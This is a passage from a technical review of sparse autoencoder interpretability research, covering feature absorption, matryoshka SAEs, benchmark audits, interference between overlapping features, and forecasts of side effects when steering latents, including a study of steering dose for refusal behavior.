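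The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Shi and colleagues report that average rates reached about 0.35. Rates were higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with fewer active latents. They varied widely between letters but followed no obvious pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained for two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

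Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting the data. The cosine threshold is barely above the typical cosine between random directions, and about 12% of random directions would pass it (calculated here). They describe it as a filter that takes little compute and avoids unnecessary ablations. The requirement of a dominant effect mainly determines which cases count as absorption, and they expect any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 to work equally well.

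Shi and colleagues point out that no one has estimated how often the criterion wrongly counts a token. The criterion also misses real cases because it ignores tokens where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed content, so Chanin and colleagues consider their rates an underestimate.

The boundary between splitting and absorption also depends partly on the 0.03 threshold. A latent for a single word covers so few of a letter's tokens that it can hardly raise the F1 score by that much, so the method never treats it as a split. The distinction makes little difference for an edit, because ablating the main latents fails on that word in either case.

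*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also found that absorption, averaged over the 26 letters, increased with width and sparsity. But the paper also describes ReLU SAEs with fewer than about 50 active latents in which the latents chosen for a letter fired on only 9% to 70% of that letter's tokens, and no other latent absorbed the rest. A main latent's failure to fire is therefore not enough to establish absorption. Some of the missing content may be in the reconstruction error, where editing latents cannot change it.

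Chanin and colleagues also tried to change which letter the model named by setting the old letter's latent to zero and the new letter's latent to its usual value. With the best SAEs at layers 7 to 9, the edit substantially replaced the old letter with the new one on average, but it worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. Latents from narrower SAEs worked better than those from wider ones. Absorption would produce both patterns, because zeroing the old latent changes nothing on a token where it is already inactive, but the experiment does not rule out other causes.

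Ablation can measure absorption only up to layer 17 of this 26-layer model. After that, attention has copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so changing the original token has little effect. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to continue in later layers, but their method cannot show that it affects behavior there.

Most of this evidence also comes from a single spelling task. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts in SAEs for GPT-2. *HiPACE* uses families from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and compares them with random groups of words. The first-letter rates still lack an estimate of false positives, which a similar control with random groups of tokens would provide.

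### SAEBench and the trend with width

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the ablation step with a measure that works at every layer. For each token, let $M$ be the amount of the probe direction that the main latents write, and let $A$ be the amount that other latents write, counting only positive contributions. If $M$ falls short of the amount in the activation itself, the absorption score is

$$\frac{A}{A + M},$$

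and otherwise it is zero. The measure includes partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents. It does not test whether the model uses the absorbed content.

With the published settings, any latent that overlaps positively with the probe counts toward $A$, however slightly. Chance overlap alone can therefore produce a substantial score (calculated here). For example, if the main latent has a cosine of 0.6 with the probe and 50 other latents with random directions are active at the same strength, the other latents' positive contributions add up to about 0.42 of that strength. The score would then be about 0.4 on roughly half of the tokens, although no latent has absorbed anything.

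Chance cannot explain the trends, however, because it would make the score rise with the number of active latents and stay flat as the dictionary gets wider. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption was lower in SAEs with more active latents. Absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents in all seven SAE designs they tested, though only slightly in the matryoshka SAE. In published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, it also got worse with width up to a million latents, including at layer 19 of the 2B model, where the ablation method cannot be used.

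Karvonen and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same 500 million tokens. A wider SAE has more to learn from the same data, so insufficient training may account for part of its higher absorption.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to reduce absorption by changing the training loss. Their SAE orders its latents and must reconstruct the activation several times, each time using only the first $m$ latents:

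$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i \Big\|^2 + \text{auxiliary loss}.$$

The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains sizes from a small fraction of the dictionary to the whole dictionary. Early latents contribute to every reconstruction, so training pushes them to learn general features.

The example of a parent feature $w_1$ and a child feature $w_2$ shows why this discourages absorption (derived here). Suppose the first reconstruction may use only the parent latent. On an input with both features, a parent latent that fires leaves a squared error of 1, because only $w_2$ is missing. A fully absorbed parent latent does not fire, which leaves a squared error of 2. With a penalty of $\lambda$ on the sum of the latent values, full absorption lowers the penalty by $0.59\lambda$ but raises the squared error by 1. It therefore gives a lower total loss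 than no absorption only if $\lambda$ is above 1.7. At $\lambda = 2$, the penalty would keep a latent for a single feature of strength 1 from firing at all.

In a constructed test with a tree of features in 20 dimensions, a standard SAE learned parent latents that did not fire when a child feature was present, while a matryoshka SAE recovered directions close to the true ones. Bussmann and colleagues also found absorption in standard SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on words for girls and women, including the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

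On Gemma 2 2B with about 40 active latents, matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard SAEs and lower cosine similarity between decoder directions, but slightly worse reconstructions. They are also prone to hedging, as described earlier. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the design does not guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

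These results help separate the effects of packing from those of the training objective. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raises the packing floor, the minimum root-mean-square overlap, by only 6%, which is too little to explain a marked rise in absorption. The sparsity objective can explain it, because a wider dictionary has room for more word-specific latents, and each of them can reduce the loss by absorbing a letter. The matryoshka comparison is more direct evidence, because absorption falls when the loss changes while the model, layer, number of latents and packing floor stay the same.

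The prediction that the minimum shift hardly rises with width remains untested, because it concerns the scores of unrelated latents and these studies did not measure shifts in those scores. The absorption results do establish that editing errors can grow with width for a reason the packing floor does not capture.

### Removing one concept and sparing others

SAEBench also scores edits by how selectively they work. Three of its tests are relevant here.

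| Test | Edit | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Zero the latents most associated with a misleading cue, such as gender | A classifier trained on biased data gets better at its real task, such as recognizing professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zero the latents most associated with one class, such as accountants | The probe for that class gets worse and the other probes do not |
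| RAVEL | Copy selected latent values from one entity to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris | The model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French |

SCR and TPP measure changes in classifiers that read the activations, whereas RAVEL measures the model's own answers. None of the three tests isolates the effect of a single latent. In SCR and TPP, Karvonen and colleagues usually zero 20 latents.

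Among SAEs with 65,000 latents and 40 to 200 active, the matryoshka design scored best on all three tests. Plain ReLU SAEs scored lowest. As dictionaries got wider, SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for matryoshka SAEs. Zeroing more latents did not remove the decline, so editing a smaller share of the dictionary does not fully explain it. In the smaller model Pythia-160M, the matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared.

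However, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), a later audit, casts doubt on two of these tests, SCR and TPP. Chanin measured the same SAEs repeatedly, followed others through training, and tested 35 more on artificial data with known features. When the edit covered 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. With edits of ten latents, SCR ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above an ideal one, which had exactly correct directions and values for the features it covered. TPP scores at that size did not correlate with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

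The RAVEL score did better in the audit. Repeated measurements of one SAE with 65,000 latents varied by only 0.2% around an average of 0.706. For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues report 0.87 for a method that learns its own directions for the task. But the audit could not test RAVEL against known features, because the artificial data contain no cities or languages.

A high RAVEL score may also be weak evidence of the quality of the learned latents. In an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, SAEs whose encoder or decoder directions stayed at or near their random starting values scored 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. This is probably because RAVEL uses thousands of examples to learn which latents to copy, and a well-chosen group can make a good edit even when each latent in it is poor.

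The audit did not cover the absorption score, so the evidence that matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption is unaffected. The evidence that they also make edits more selective is much weaker, because it rests on two tests that failed the audit and a third on which nearly random directions score as well as trained ones.

### What wider dictionaries add

First-letter tests cover a small part of a dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) instead compares whole dictionaries by stitching, or moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. The comparison used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2-small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

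Inserting a latent can improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction, which suggests that the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked, or it can make the reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE writes the same content twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by decoder cosine. They classified a latent as new if its highest cosine with any direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 in GPT-2-small or 0.4 in Gemma.

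Shi and colleagues report that adding all the new latents reduced the squared error by about 10%. Bussmann and colleagues cite the finding that after the dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts. The rest represented similar content with fewer latents active at a time. Random variation between training runs does not fully explain the difference, since in two SAEs with 3,072 latents each, trained from different random starting points, 94% of the latents in one had a match of at least 0.7 in the other.

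The cosine rule would not detect absorption like that in the "short" case. A latent for one word could have a low cosine with every direction in the smaller dictionary, and so count as new, even though it also adds first-letter information that the smaller dictionary already represents. The rule therefore separates new from repeated content approximately.

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with colors and shapes. A small SAE might have three latents for colors and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one. The sparsity penalty favors the larger set even if the model handles color and shape separately.

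They looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Shi and colleagues report that a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents explained 55% of the variance in 49,152 decoder directions, using about four parts for each direction.

If the four parts are perpendicular and equally strong, each has a cosine of about 0.37 with the latent's decoder direction (calculated here). Steering the Einstein latent by $\alpha$ would then add $0.37\alpha$ of "scientist" and the same amount of "Germany". Two latents that share one such part and nothing else would have a cosine of 0.14, about four times the random level in GPT-2-small's 768 dimensions but far below the 0.7 that Leask and colleagues require for a match. Latents can therefore share meaningful content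 without being close neighbors, as with "short".

These decompositions describe the SAE's weights. Shi and colleagues note that the meta-SAE tests did not involve activations or interventions, so it is unknown whether GPT-2-small itself builds its representation of Einstein from these parts.

Splitting in GPT-2-small can also be hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Makelov and colleagues on sentences with two names, in which the model has to work out who receives something. The model needs an attribute with two values that concerns the position of the names, and the SAE spread this attribute over at least ten latents. The latents fired on small, mostly separate groups of prompts with no apparent common meaning, so ablating one would probably leave the attribute in place on most prompts. Shi and colleagues found no study that tests whether these latents have different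 roles in the model or are arbitrary pieces of a single feature.

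## Chance overlap and meaningful overlap in trained networks

The packing bounds concern overlap that exists because a space has too few dimensions. Such overlap should affect unrelated features as often as related ones. SAE training can add more overlap through absorption and splitting. Related features may also have similar directions because the overlap is useful to the network, and an edit that removes it could do damage.

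### Correlated features that help each other

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on features that were known but realistically correlated. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage from Wikipedia. The autoencoder compresses this record into $m$ numbers and reads each word back along the direction it was written in:

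$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

If words occurred independently, the sum over $j$ would be noise that the network has to keep small and filter out, here with the ReLU and a negative bias. But in an example constructed for this report, two features always occur together with the same value $t$, and the network has one dimension for both. The network can write and read each feature with weight $1/\sqrt2$. Each readout then gets $t/2$ from its own feature and $t/2$ from the other, which add up to the correct value, $t$.

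This arrangement also works with smaller weights. The squared lengths of the two directions add up to 1, rather than the 2 needed if each feature supplied its whole reading alone. Prieto and colleagues show that when the data vary along only $m$ directions, a total squared length of $m$ is enough for any number of features. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, therefore favors overlap between correlated features. If the word data met this condition exactly, a network with 1,000 dimensions would get only 10% of the average word's reading from the word itself and 90% from other words (calculated here).

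Real text meets the condition only approximately, but the effect is still large. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" supply much of the rest, and interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contain "Christmas". The effect is even clearer for "Beatles", which the network hardly recovers without related words. When those related words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative bias prevent a false positive.

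A network can benefit from some overlap between features and still need to filter out interference. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed the nonlinearity. Words clustered by meaning in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. They found similar clusters in a two-layer transformer trained to list the words it had already seen, which is still far from an ordinary language model.

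Features can also overlap because the network computes with something they share. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to determine whether one American city lies north, south, east or west of another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the cities were not correlated, but the network still arranged them like a map. Keeping only the directions for the coordinates reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions reduced it to 22%. Neighboring cities overlap because they have similar coordinates, and making their directions perpendicular would destroy the map.

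### Useful and harmful weights

Overlap also affects the connections between features. If one component writes along $w_j$ and another reads along $v_i$, the product $v_i \cdot w_j$ acts as a weight between them, even if the network has no use for that connection. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these unwanted weights interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal Anthropic note, and ask readers to place low confidence in the results.

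The note gives two ways to identify interference weights. The first is to compare each weight with the ideal weight the network would have if space were not limited. The second is to remove the weight and measure the change in the loss. The loss increases if the weight was useful, and stays the same or decreases if it was an interference weight.

The simplest model passes 100 features through 20 dimensions and should copy each feature only to its own output. By the first definition, all 9,900 weights between different features are interference, which is 99% of the total (calculated here). When Olah and colleagues trained a second copy from another random start, the useful weights were similar in both copies, but the interference weights were not. In a harder task with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

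In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) apply the second definition to a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replace its MLP layer with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate the layer's output. Writing out every direct connection between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output logits turns the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights.

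One of these weights runs from the token "IN" to the output "utions". It is the largest weight from "IN" to any output, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight does little harm because other parts of the model vote strongly against "utions". To capture this, Turner and colleagues measure a weight's effectiveness, which for a weight $w$ into the logit of token $j$ is

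$$\tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the strength of the source and $p_j$ is the probability of the token. A large weight is ineffective if its target is never plausible when its source is active. Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when one removes the weight.

In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect, leaving about 40% harmful. Many of these averages were too close to zero for their sign to be certain. But the helpful weights together lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it (calculated from the published sums), and 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of that reduction. Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.4.

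Trained models contain a great deal of chance overlap, but it has little effect on ordinary text. The exact fractions may not carry over to larger models. Turner and colleagues trained their models without weight decay, which should make useful overlap less common, and they stopped training while the loss was still falling.

An edit can change which weights matter (this is an inference). The effectiveness formula averages over natural text, where the source "IN" has a fixed strength and the target "utions" is implausible. Steering can raise the source's strength $s$ far above its natural value, and effectiveness grows with $s^2$. Steering can also activate a source in contexts where the target is plausible. Interference that has little effect on ordinary text can then become a visible side effect.

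### Decoder cosines compared with chance

If overlap in SAE dictionaries came only from packing, decoder cosines should be distributed like those of random directions. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai et al., 2025) reports the distribution for one layer of Pythia-70M, using an SAE with 32,768 latents. About 14.5% of the cosines are 0.1 or more. Random directions in that model's $n = 512$ dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so only about 2.4% of pairs would have a cosine above 0.1 in absolute value (calculated here).

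A direction shared by all the latents could explain much of this excess. If every latent had a cosine of 0.24 with one common direction, such as the average activation, about 15% of otherwise random pairs would reach 0.1 (calculated here). But a common direction cannot explain the largest cosines. Among 32,768 random directions, the highest cosine between any two would be about 0.26, or about 0.3 with the common component added. Gong and colleagues found many pairs above 0.4. Such pairs were still rare, and when the researchers grouped latents at that level, most latents were each alone in a cluster.

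The SAE objective could have produced the high cosines, so a useful control is an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing. Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs by the same recipe on a language model and on a copy with random weights. For the random copy, mean squared interference was 0.38% to 0.65% above the floor in all ten layers they compared, whereas the published decoders reached 20%. They conclude that the excess comes from what the model learned and not from fitting an SAE.

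This rules out SAE training as the only cause, but it does not show that the model's own features overlap. Absorption requires one feature to imply another, as "short" implies "starts with S". A random model may not represent such features, so overlap caused by absorption could disappear in the copy too. The measure is also an average over the dictionary, so it does not show whether a particular pair is related in meaning.

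### Overlaps shared by two models

Chance overlaps should differ from one model to the next, as interference weights did in the toy model. Gong and colleagues looked for overlaps that recur in Pythia-70M and GPT-2-small, which have separately trained SAEs. They used a language model to describe each latent, and compared the descriptions. They selected pairs of latents that had a decoder cosine above 0.4 but very different descriptions, and kept a pair only if a similar one existed in the other model.

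The search produced 459,229 pairs. A large number is not surprising in itself, because a single dictionary of 32,768 latents contains more than 500 million possible pairs. One recurring combination was locations with programming-language data types.

Two language models then looked for less obvious links, such as shared themes or causes. At least one found a plausible link for 27.7% of the pairs. In a stricter test, one model had to choose the more closely related of two pairs whose descriptions were equally similar. It chose the pair with the higher cosine 64.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the overlap therefore reflects meaning that the short descriptions leave out, but nobody has found a meaning for most of the pairs.

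Pushing a small model along one latent made words associated with an apparently unrelated latent more likely, and the effect was larger for pairs with higher cosine similarity. Overlaps shared by the two small models helped predict effects in larger models for some categories, such as locations, but not for others.

These experiments do not establish that the overlap has a purpose. Two directions with a cosine of 0.4 share a component, and adding that component can promote the same words whether or not the overlap arose by chance. Gong and colleagues also kept the dose that worked best for each sentence, so their results show what effects are possible but overstate the typical side effect. The recurrence across models is better evidence against pure chance, because the same accidental overlap would not be expected to appear in separately trained models.

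### Latents that vanish when a prompt becomes more specific

If overlap acts as noise, it should sometimes turn off latents that ought to stay on. *Beyond a Bag of Features*, published in August 2026, tests this with phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding the adjective should add latents at the noun without removing any. Across 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, 20% to 60% of the noun's latents typically disappeared. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss.

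In the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 80% of the vanished latents that had been active at earlier layers had scores near zero at the noun. If the adjective had strongly opposed these latents, their scores would have been clearly negative, as they were in Mistral 7B.

The steering simulation described earlier added up to 2,000 random latent directions to the activation for the bare noun. In some layers of the Gemma models, this silenced about as many latents as real adjectives did. But the simulation silenced latents mainly in early and middle layers, while real adjectives tended to silence more in deeper layers. The simulation also gave very different results for Gemma than for GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, although real adjectives silenced similar shares of latents in all of them. Because of these mismatches, the paper treats interference as a partial explanation at most.

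There are two reasons to read this result narrowly, both of them this report's own observations. First, the researchers scaled the added vector to the length of the original activation, which is a very large edit. Second, when every coefficient is positive, even a weak component shared by the latents dominates their sum. If each latent had a cosine of only 0.1 with some common direction, the sum of 1,500 of them would have a cosine of about 0.96 with it. So the simulation may mostly measure a push along one direction rather than the combined effect of many chance overlaps.

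Tests with random latents also cannot detect meaningful overlap. The latents for "yellow" may overlap with those for "shovel" in ways that random latents do not, or the model may represent a yellow shovel differently from a shovel plus yellowness. Absorption is another possible explanation, but matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed similar trends.

### Consequences for an edit

If overlap is noise, its side effects on any one unrelated feature should be small and should change when the model is retrained. Removing the overlap should then make an edit cleaner with little downside. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) follows this reasoning and fine-tunes an SAE with a penalty on overlap between its directions, so that intervening on one feature does not affect the others.

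If the model uses the overlap between features, some side effects are part of the intended change. In the example of two features that share one dimension, turning up feature 1 by $\alpha$ raises both readings by $\alpha/2$, and no edit can raise one without the other. In the word autoencoder, removing the contribution of "December" from a passage about Christmas would also weaken the reading of "Christmas". An edit that suppresses "December" while raising "Christmas" would partly cancel itself and produce a combination that is rare in training.

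Decoder cosine alone cannot tell which case applies. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have the same decoder direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together. They also derive how similar the effects of ablating two latents are when the rest of the model is linear, with a constant Jacobian $J$:

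$$\text{similarity of effects} = \rho_{jk} \cdot \cos(J d_j,\, J d_k),$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ measures how much the two latents fire together, from 0 to 1. As shown earlier, decoder cosine says little about the second factor, and even perpendicular latents can have identical effects.

Steering at a fixed dose removes the factor $\rho_{jk}$, because the edit does not depend on when the latents fire (derived here). Two latents that never fire together can therefore have identical effects when steered, even though their effects are unrelated when ablated.

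Training puts little pressure on a network to separate features that are never active together. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model on two groups of features that were never active at the same time. The weights between the groups varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. Ablation on real inputs would hardly reveal such overlaps, but steering can activate a feature from one group while features from the other are active. Forecasts of steering side effects therefore need to account for overlap with latents that never normally fire alongside the edited one. Duan computes decoder geometry and co-activation as separate predictors, so the two can be compared.

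## Forecasting a latent's side effects from its geometry

If overlapping directions cause side effects, it should be possible to predict from an SAE's weights which latents are safest to edit. Two studies from 2026 tested forecasts of this kind. In June, Duan tried to predict how widely the effects of steering a latent would spread. In September, Khan and colleagues tried to predict how strongly one must steer a latent to change the model's behavior. Crowding had some predictive value in both studies, but not in every model.

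### Three hundred latents in four models

Duan sampled 300 latents from a published SAE for each of four models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, excluding latents that almost never or almost always fire. Each test added a latent's decoder direction, at a dose of 1, to the last token of a 48-token passage from Wikipedia. The passages for each latent included some where it fired strongly, some where it fired weakly or not at all, and some chosen at random.

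Collateral spread is the count described earlier, of latents in a downstream panel that move by more than 0.05, with or without division by the size of the logit change. Stability measures whether the edit has the same effect in different passages. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the logits on passage $i$ and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over $m$ passages, then

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\big(\Delta\ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta\ell}\big).$$

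A second version uses the absolute value of each cosine, so that effects in opposite directions also count as consistent.

The predictors come from four families, and none of them requires steering:

- **Decoder geometry:** the lengths of the encoder and decoder directions, the cosine between them, and crowding.
- **Activation statistics:** how often and how strongly the latent fires.
- **Co-activation:** how many other latents fire with it, and how evenly.
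- **Direct effect on the logits:** what the decoder direction would do to the logits if it skipped all the layers in between.

Duan combined the predictors by ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. Duan fit the regression on four-fifths of the latents and tested it on the rest, repeating this until each fifth had been the test set. The score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured values, which compares only their ranks. It is 1 when the predicted order matches the measured order exactly and about 0 when the two are unrelated.

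### Predicting collateral spread

In GPT-2-small, crowding alone had a correlation of 0.466 with the number of later latents that moved, and no other single predictor did better. The table shows the cross-validated scores for predicting this count in all four models.

| Predictors | GPT-2-small | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 0.000 | −0.050 | 0.138 | 0.018 |
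| Activation strength | 0.301 | 0.019 | 0.293 | 0.247 |
| Co-activation | 0.202 | 0.190 | 0.107 | – |
| Crowding | 0.433 | −0.054 | 0.172 | – |
| All decoder geometry | 0.512 | 0.087 | 0.329 | 0.540 |
| Direct effect on the logits | 0.056 | 0.588 | −0.039 | 0.511 |
| Everything except activation strength | 0.556 | 0.613 | 0.381 | 0.631 |

Geometry predicted spread better than co-activation did in GPT-2-small and Gemma, but worse in Pythia. The best predictor differed between models. In Pythia, the direct effect on the logits predicted spread well, while geometry barely predicted it. That may be because Duan edited Pythia after the fifth of its six layers, so the edit passed through only one more layer before the output.

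Duan notes that crowding is highest in GPT-2-small and Pythia, at 0.390 and 0.369, and suggests that this is why geometry is informative there. The stability results fit this explanation, since crowding was the best single predictor in both models, but the results for collateral spread don't. Pythia is almost as crowded as GPT-2-small, yet crowding didn't predict spread in Pythia. The models also differ in the type of SAE and the position of the edited layer, and four cases are too few to tell which difference matters.

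The Llama score of 0.540 partly reflects the size of the edit. Decoder directions have equal length in the SAEs for the other three models but vary in length in the Llama SAE, so the same dose moves the activation further for some Llama latents than for others. Decoder length alone correlated at 0.414 with the count and 0.727 with the size of the logit change. Geometry's score fell to 0.274 when the target was the count divided by the logit change.

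Dividing by the logit change is an imperfect correction because the logit change includes unintended effects. An edit that disturbs many unrelated tokens has a larger denominator, which can make it look cleaner. Duan also found that the stability forecasts still held after adjusting for the size of the effect and the latent's natural activation in every model except Gemma. The published checks do not include the same adjustment for collateral spread.

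### Effects that change direction between contexts

Geometry predicted stability in all four models, with scores of 0.517 in GPT-2-small, 0.389 in Pythia, 0.293 in Gemma and 0.368 in Llama. In tests with 256 fresh passages, stability itself was above 0.8 in Pythia but only 0.07 to 0.10 in Gemma. Stability would still be about 0.06 (calculated here) if every passage produced an equally large logit change in an unrelated direction, so the effects in Gemma were barely consistent.

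Rounding errors could explain some of this inconsistency. The average logit in Gemma moved by only about 0.07 (calculated from the length of the logit change and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens). The 16-bit format bfloat16 represents numbers between 8 and 16 in steps of 0.0625. If Duan ran the model in that format, the rounding errors could be as large as the effect of the edit.

Rounding is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a July 2026 study, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found similar inconsistency with a different edit. The study ablated the same latent in many contexts and compared the directions of the resulting logit changes. It used three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, also at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

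One group of latents came from a test of factual knowledge about cities and countries. Of the 10,632 latents with at least eight usable contexts, only 25 pushed the logits in one consistent direction. Another 19% had effects with a simpler structure, usually involving a few directions. The rest had diffuse effects or fitted none of the patterns. These figures are totals over the three SAEs, calculated for this report.

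The other group contained latents that fire reliably when the model copies a word, applies a rule from the prompt or translates. Only three of 239 had a consistent direction. These latents still mattered for the tasks. Ablating nine of them together in one SAE reduced accuracy on a word-association task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average. A latent that helps with copying has to raise the logit for "apple" in one prompt and for "car" in another, so it can be useful without a fixed effect on the logits.

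The study compares only the directions of effects, so a very weak effect counts as much as a strong one. Its categories also depend on chosen cutoffs. But the result limits any forecast from the dictionary. Ablation always removes the same decoder direction, so differences in the direction of the effect must arise in the later layers. The SAE's weights give one set of overlaps per latent, whatever the prompt, so they can predict at most an average over contexts.

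### Choosing latents before steering them

A forecast could still be useful for choosing between latents. To test this, Duan trained the regression on some latents and used it to rank others on a combined measure of high stability and low collateral spread. The highest-ranked latents became the "clean" group and the lowest-ranked the "messy" group, with 25 to 32 latents in each. Duan chose both groups from latents with similar predicted effect sizes, then steered those latents on new passages.

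| Model | Predictors | Stability, clean vs. messy | p | Collateral per unit of logit change, clean vs. messy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | Geometry | 0.610 vs. 0.538 | <0.001 | 3.486 vs. 4.010 | 0.020 |
| Pythia-70M | All except activation strength | 0.879 vs. 0.803 | <0.001 | 0.682 vs. 0.707 | 0.62 |
| Pythia-70M | Geometry | 0.843 vs. 0.815 | 0.028 | 0.698 vs. 0.733 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B | All except activation strength | 0.174 vs. 0.214 | 0.13 | 0.433 vs. 0.450 | 0.002 |
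| Gemma 2 2B | Geometry | 0.196 vs. 0.212 | 0.85 | 0.440 vs. 0.444 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All except activation strength | 0.220 vs. 0.212 | 0.28 | 0.209 vs. 0.281 | <0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Geometry | 0.216 vs. 0.209 | 0.33 | 0.221 vs. 0.267 | 0.040 |

The stability columns use absolute cosines, which is why the Gemma values are higher than those above.

Screening improved both measures only in GPT-2-small. There, steering a clean latent moved about 12 latents in the panel, compared with 15 for a messy one. Collateral spread fell most clearly in Llama, by 26%, while clean and messy latents had almost the same effect on the logits. In Gemma it fell by only 4%.

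In Pythia, with all predictors except activation strength, clean latents moved slightly more latents than messy ones, 25.9 against 23.3. They scored lower on collateral spread only because they also changed the logits more, which made the denominator larger.

Ranking latents by geometry alone significantly reduced collateral spread in GPT-2-small and Llama. Neither result remains significant under the strictest of Duan's corrections for multiple comparisons, though the GPT-2 result remains significant under a weaker one. Geometry therefore helps to rank latents, but the reduction in side effects is modest and uncertain.

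Duan repeated the Llama experiment with SAEs of about 128,000 latents instead of 32,000. The regression still beat the simple baselines, by an average of 0.420 over firing frequency and 0.266 over activation strength, compared with 0.451 and 0.386 in the smaller SAEs. But screening became less reliable. With all predictors except activation strength, the clean group did better on both measures, though not significantly. With geometry alone, the clean group had slightly more collateral spread than the messy one.

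This comparison does not test whether side effects grow with dictionary width, because the SAE used to measure the later latents changed along with the steered SAE. The same disturbance could therefore produce a different count.

### How much force a latent needs

Khan and colleagues studied one behavior, refusing requests. They defined a latent's steerability as the smallest dose that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts, and they tried eight positive doses between 0.25 and 20. They tested latents that fired more on such prompts than on neutral text and that changed next-token probabilities when clamped.

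Crowded latents generally needed a lower dose. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the required dose and a latent's mean cosine with its 50 nearest neighbors. A negative value means that crowded latents were easier to steer.

| Model and layer | Latents in dictionary | Never reached the threshold | Correlation, excluding those | Correlation, all latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 12% | −0.288 | −0.206 |
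| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 65,536 | 11% | −0.435 | −0.394 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 16,384 | 27% | −0.512 | −0.222 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 3% | −0.546 | −0.523 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 16,384 | 46% | −0.327 | −0.258 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 131,072 | 0% | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 131,072 | 0% | −0.220 | −0.220 |
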